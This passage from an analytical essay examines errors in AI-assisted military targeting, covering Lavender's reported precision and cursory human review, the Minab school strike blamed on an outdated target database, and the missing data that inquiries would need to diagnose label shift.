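| Non-members, whom it wrongly listed | 47,000 (more than the whole list) | Impossible |

Abraham's sources said the army had checked several hundred of the system's selections by hand and found 90 percent of them correct. This points to the first row, which does not depend on the invented figures. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error alone would mean that between about 2,400 and 5,000 people were wrongly listed.

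That precision holds only for the list the army sampled. Lowering the threshold to produce more names, or applying the system to a population with fewer militants, would reduce it, as in the district. The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as a link to Hamas, since someone with a link may still be a civilian.

A reviewer would have needed time to find the remaining errors, but one of Abraham's sources said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Abraham's sources said that reviewers mainly confirmed that the person was a man, which could not show whether he was a civilian.

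### The school in Minab

A strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people on 28 February 2026. Within days, critics blamed AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who attribute the strike to a list of fixed targets that analysts had built up over decades.

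The New Indian Express summarizes a later Bloomberg account, which cites officials familiar with an unpublished Pentagon investigation. According to that account, the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database.

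No published account suggests that a classifier mistook the school for a barracks, so base rates in a training set cannot explain the error. The site's record had not been updated after the site changed, and reweighting classifier scores would not have corrected it. The relevant proportion is the share of database entries that are out of date, which nobody has published. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so if one entry in 100 was outdated, about ten of those sites would have been wrongly listed.

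The reviewers' confidence is closer to what the experiments found. Intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders all handled the target, and confidence in its military status reportedly stayed high throughout. They all relied on the same record, so their approvals were not independent checks. Some personnel reportedly expected the Maven Smart System, the campaign's Palantir targeting software, to catch outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Central Command's team for assessing civilian risk had shrunk from ten people to one and did not review the site.

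### What inquiries have published

None of the published accounts of these cases gives both the mix of objects the classifier processed and its error rate for each class. The Patriot inquiry published a base rate, but Brookings' account of it includes no rate of false classifications. Lavender's reported figure is an error rate without a base rate, and the accuracy figures for Maven come without a definition of what counts as an error. The Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab or its second review of Barisha.

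Investigators may not even be able to establish whether software was involved. In February 2024, an American strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that computer vision had helped find the targets of that night's strikes. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that the military had used AI, then that it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose the target.

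Investigators would need three things to diagnose label shift: the classifier's test results for each class, the class proportions in its training data, and the true class of a random sample of the objects it scored in the field, including those it did not flag. If recall and the false-alarm rates matched the test but precision had fallen, a change in the mix of objects would be the likely cause. Strike records alone are not enough, because they leave out every object that the classifier cleared or an operator rejected.
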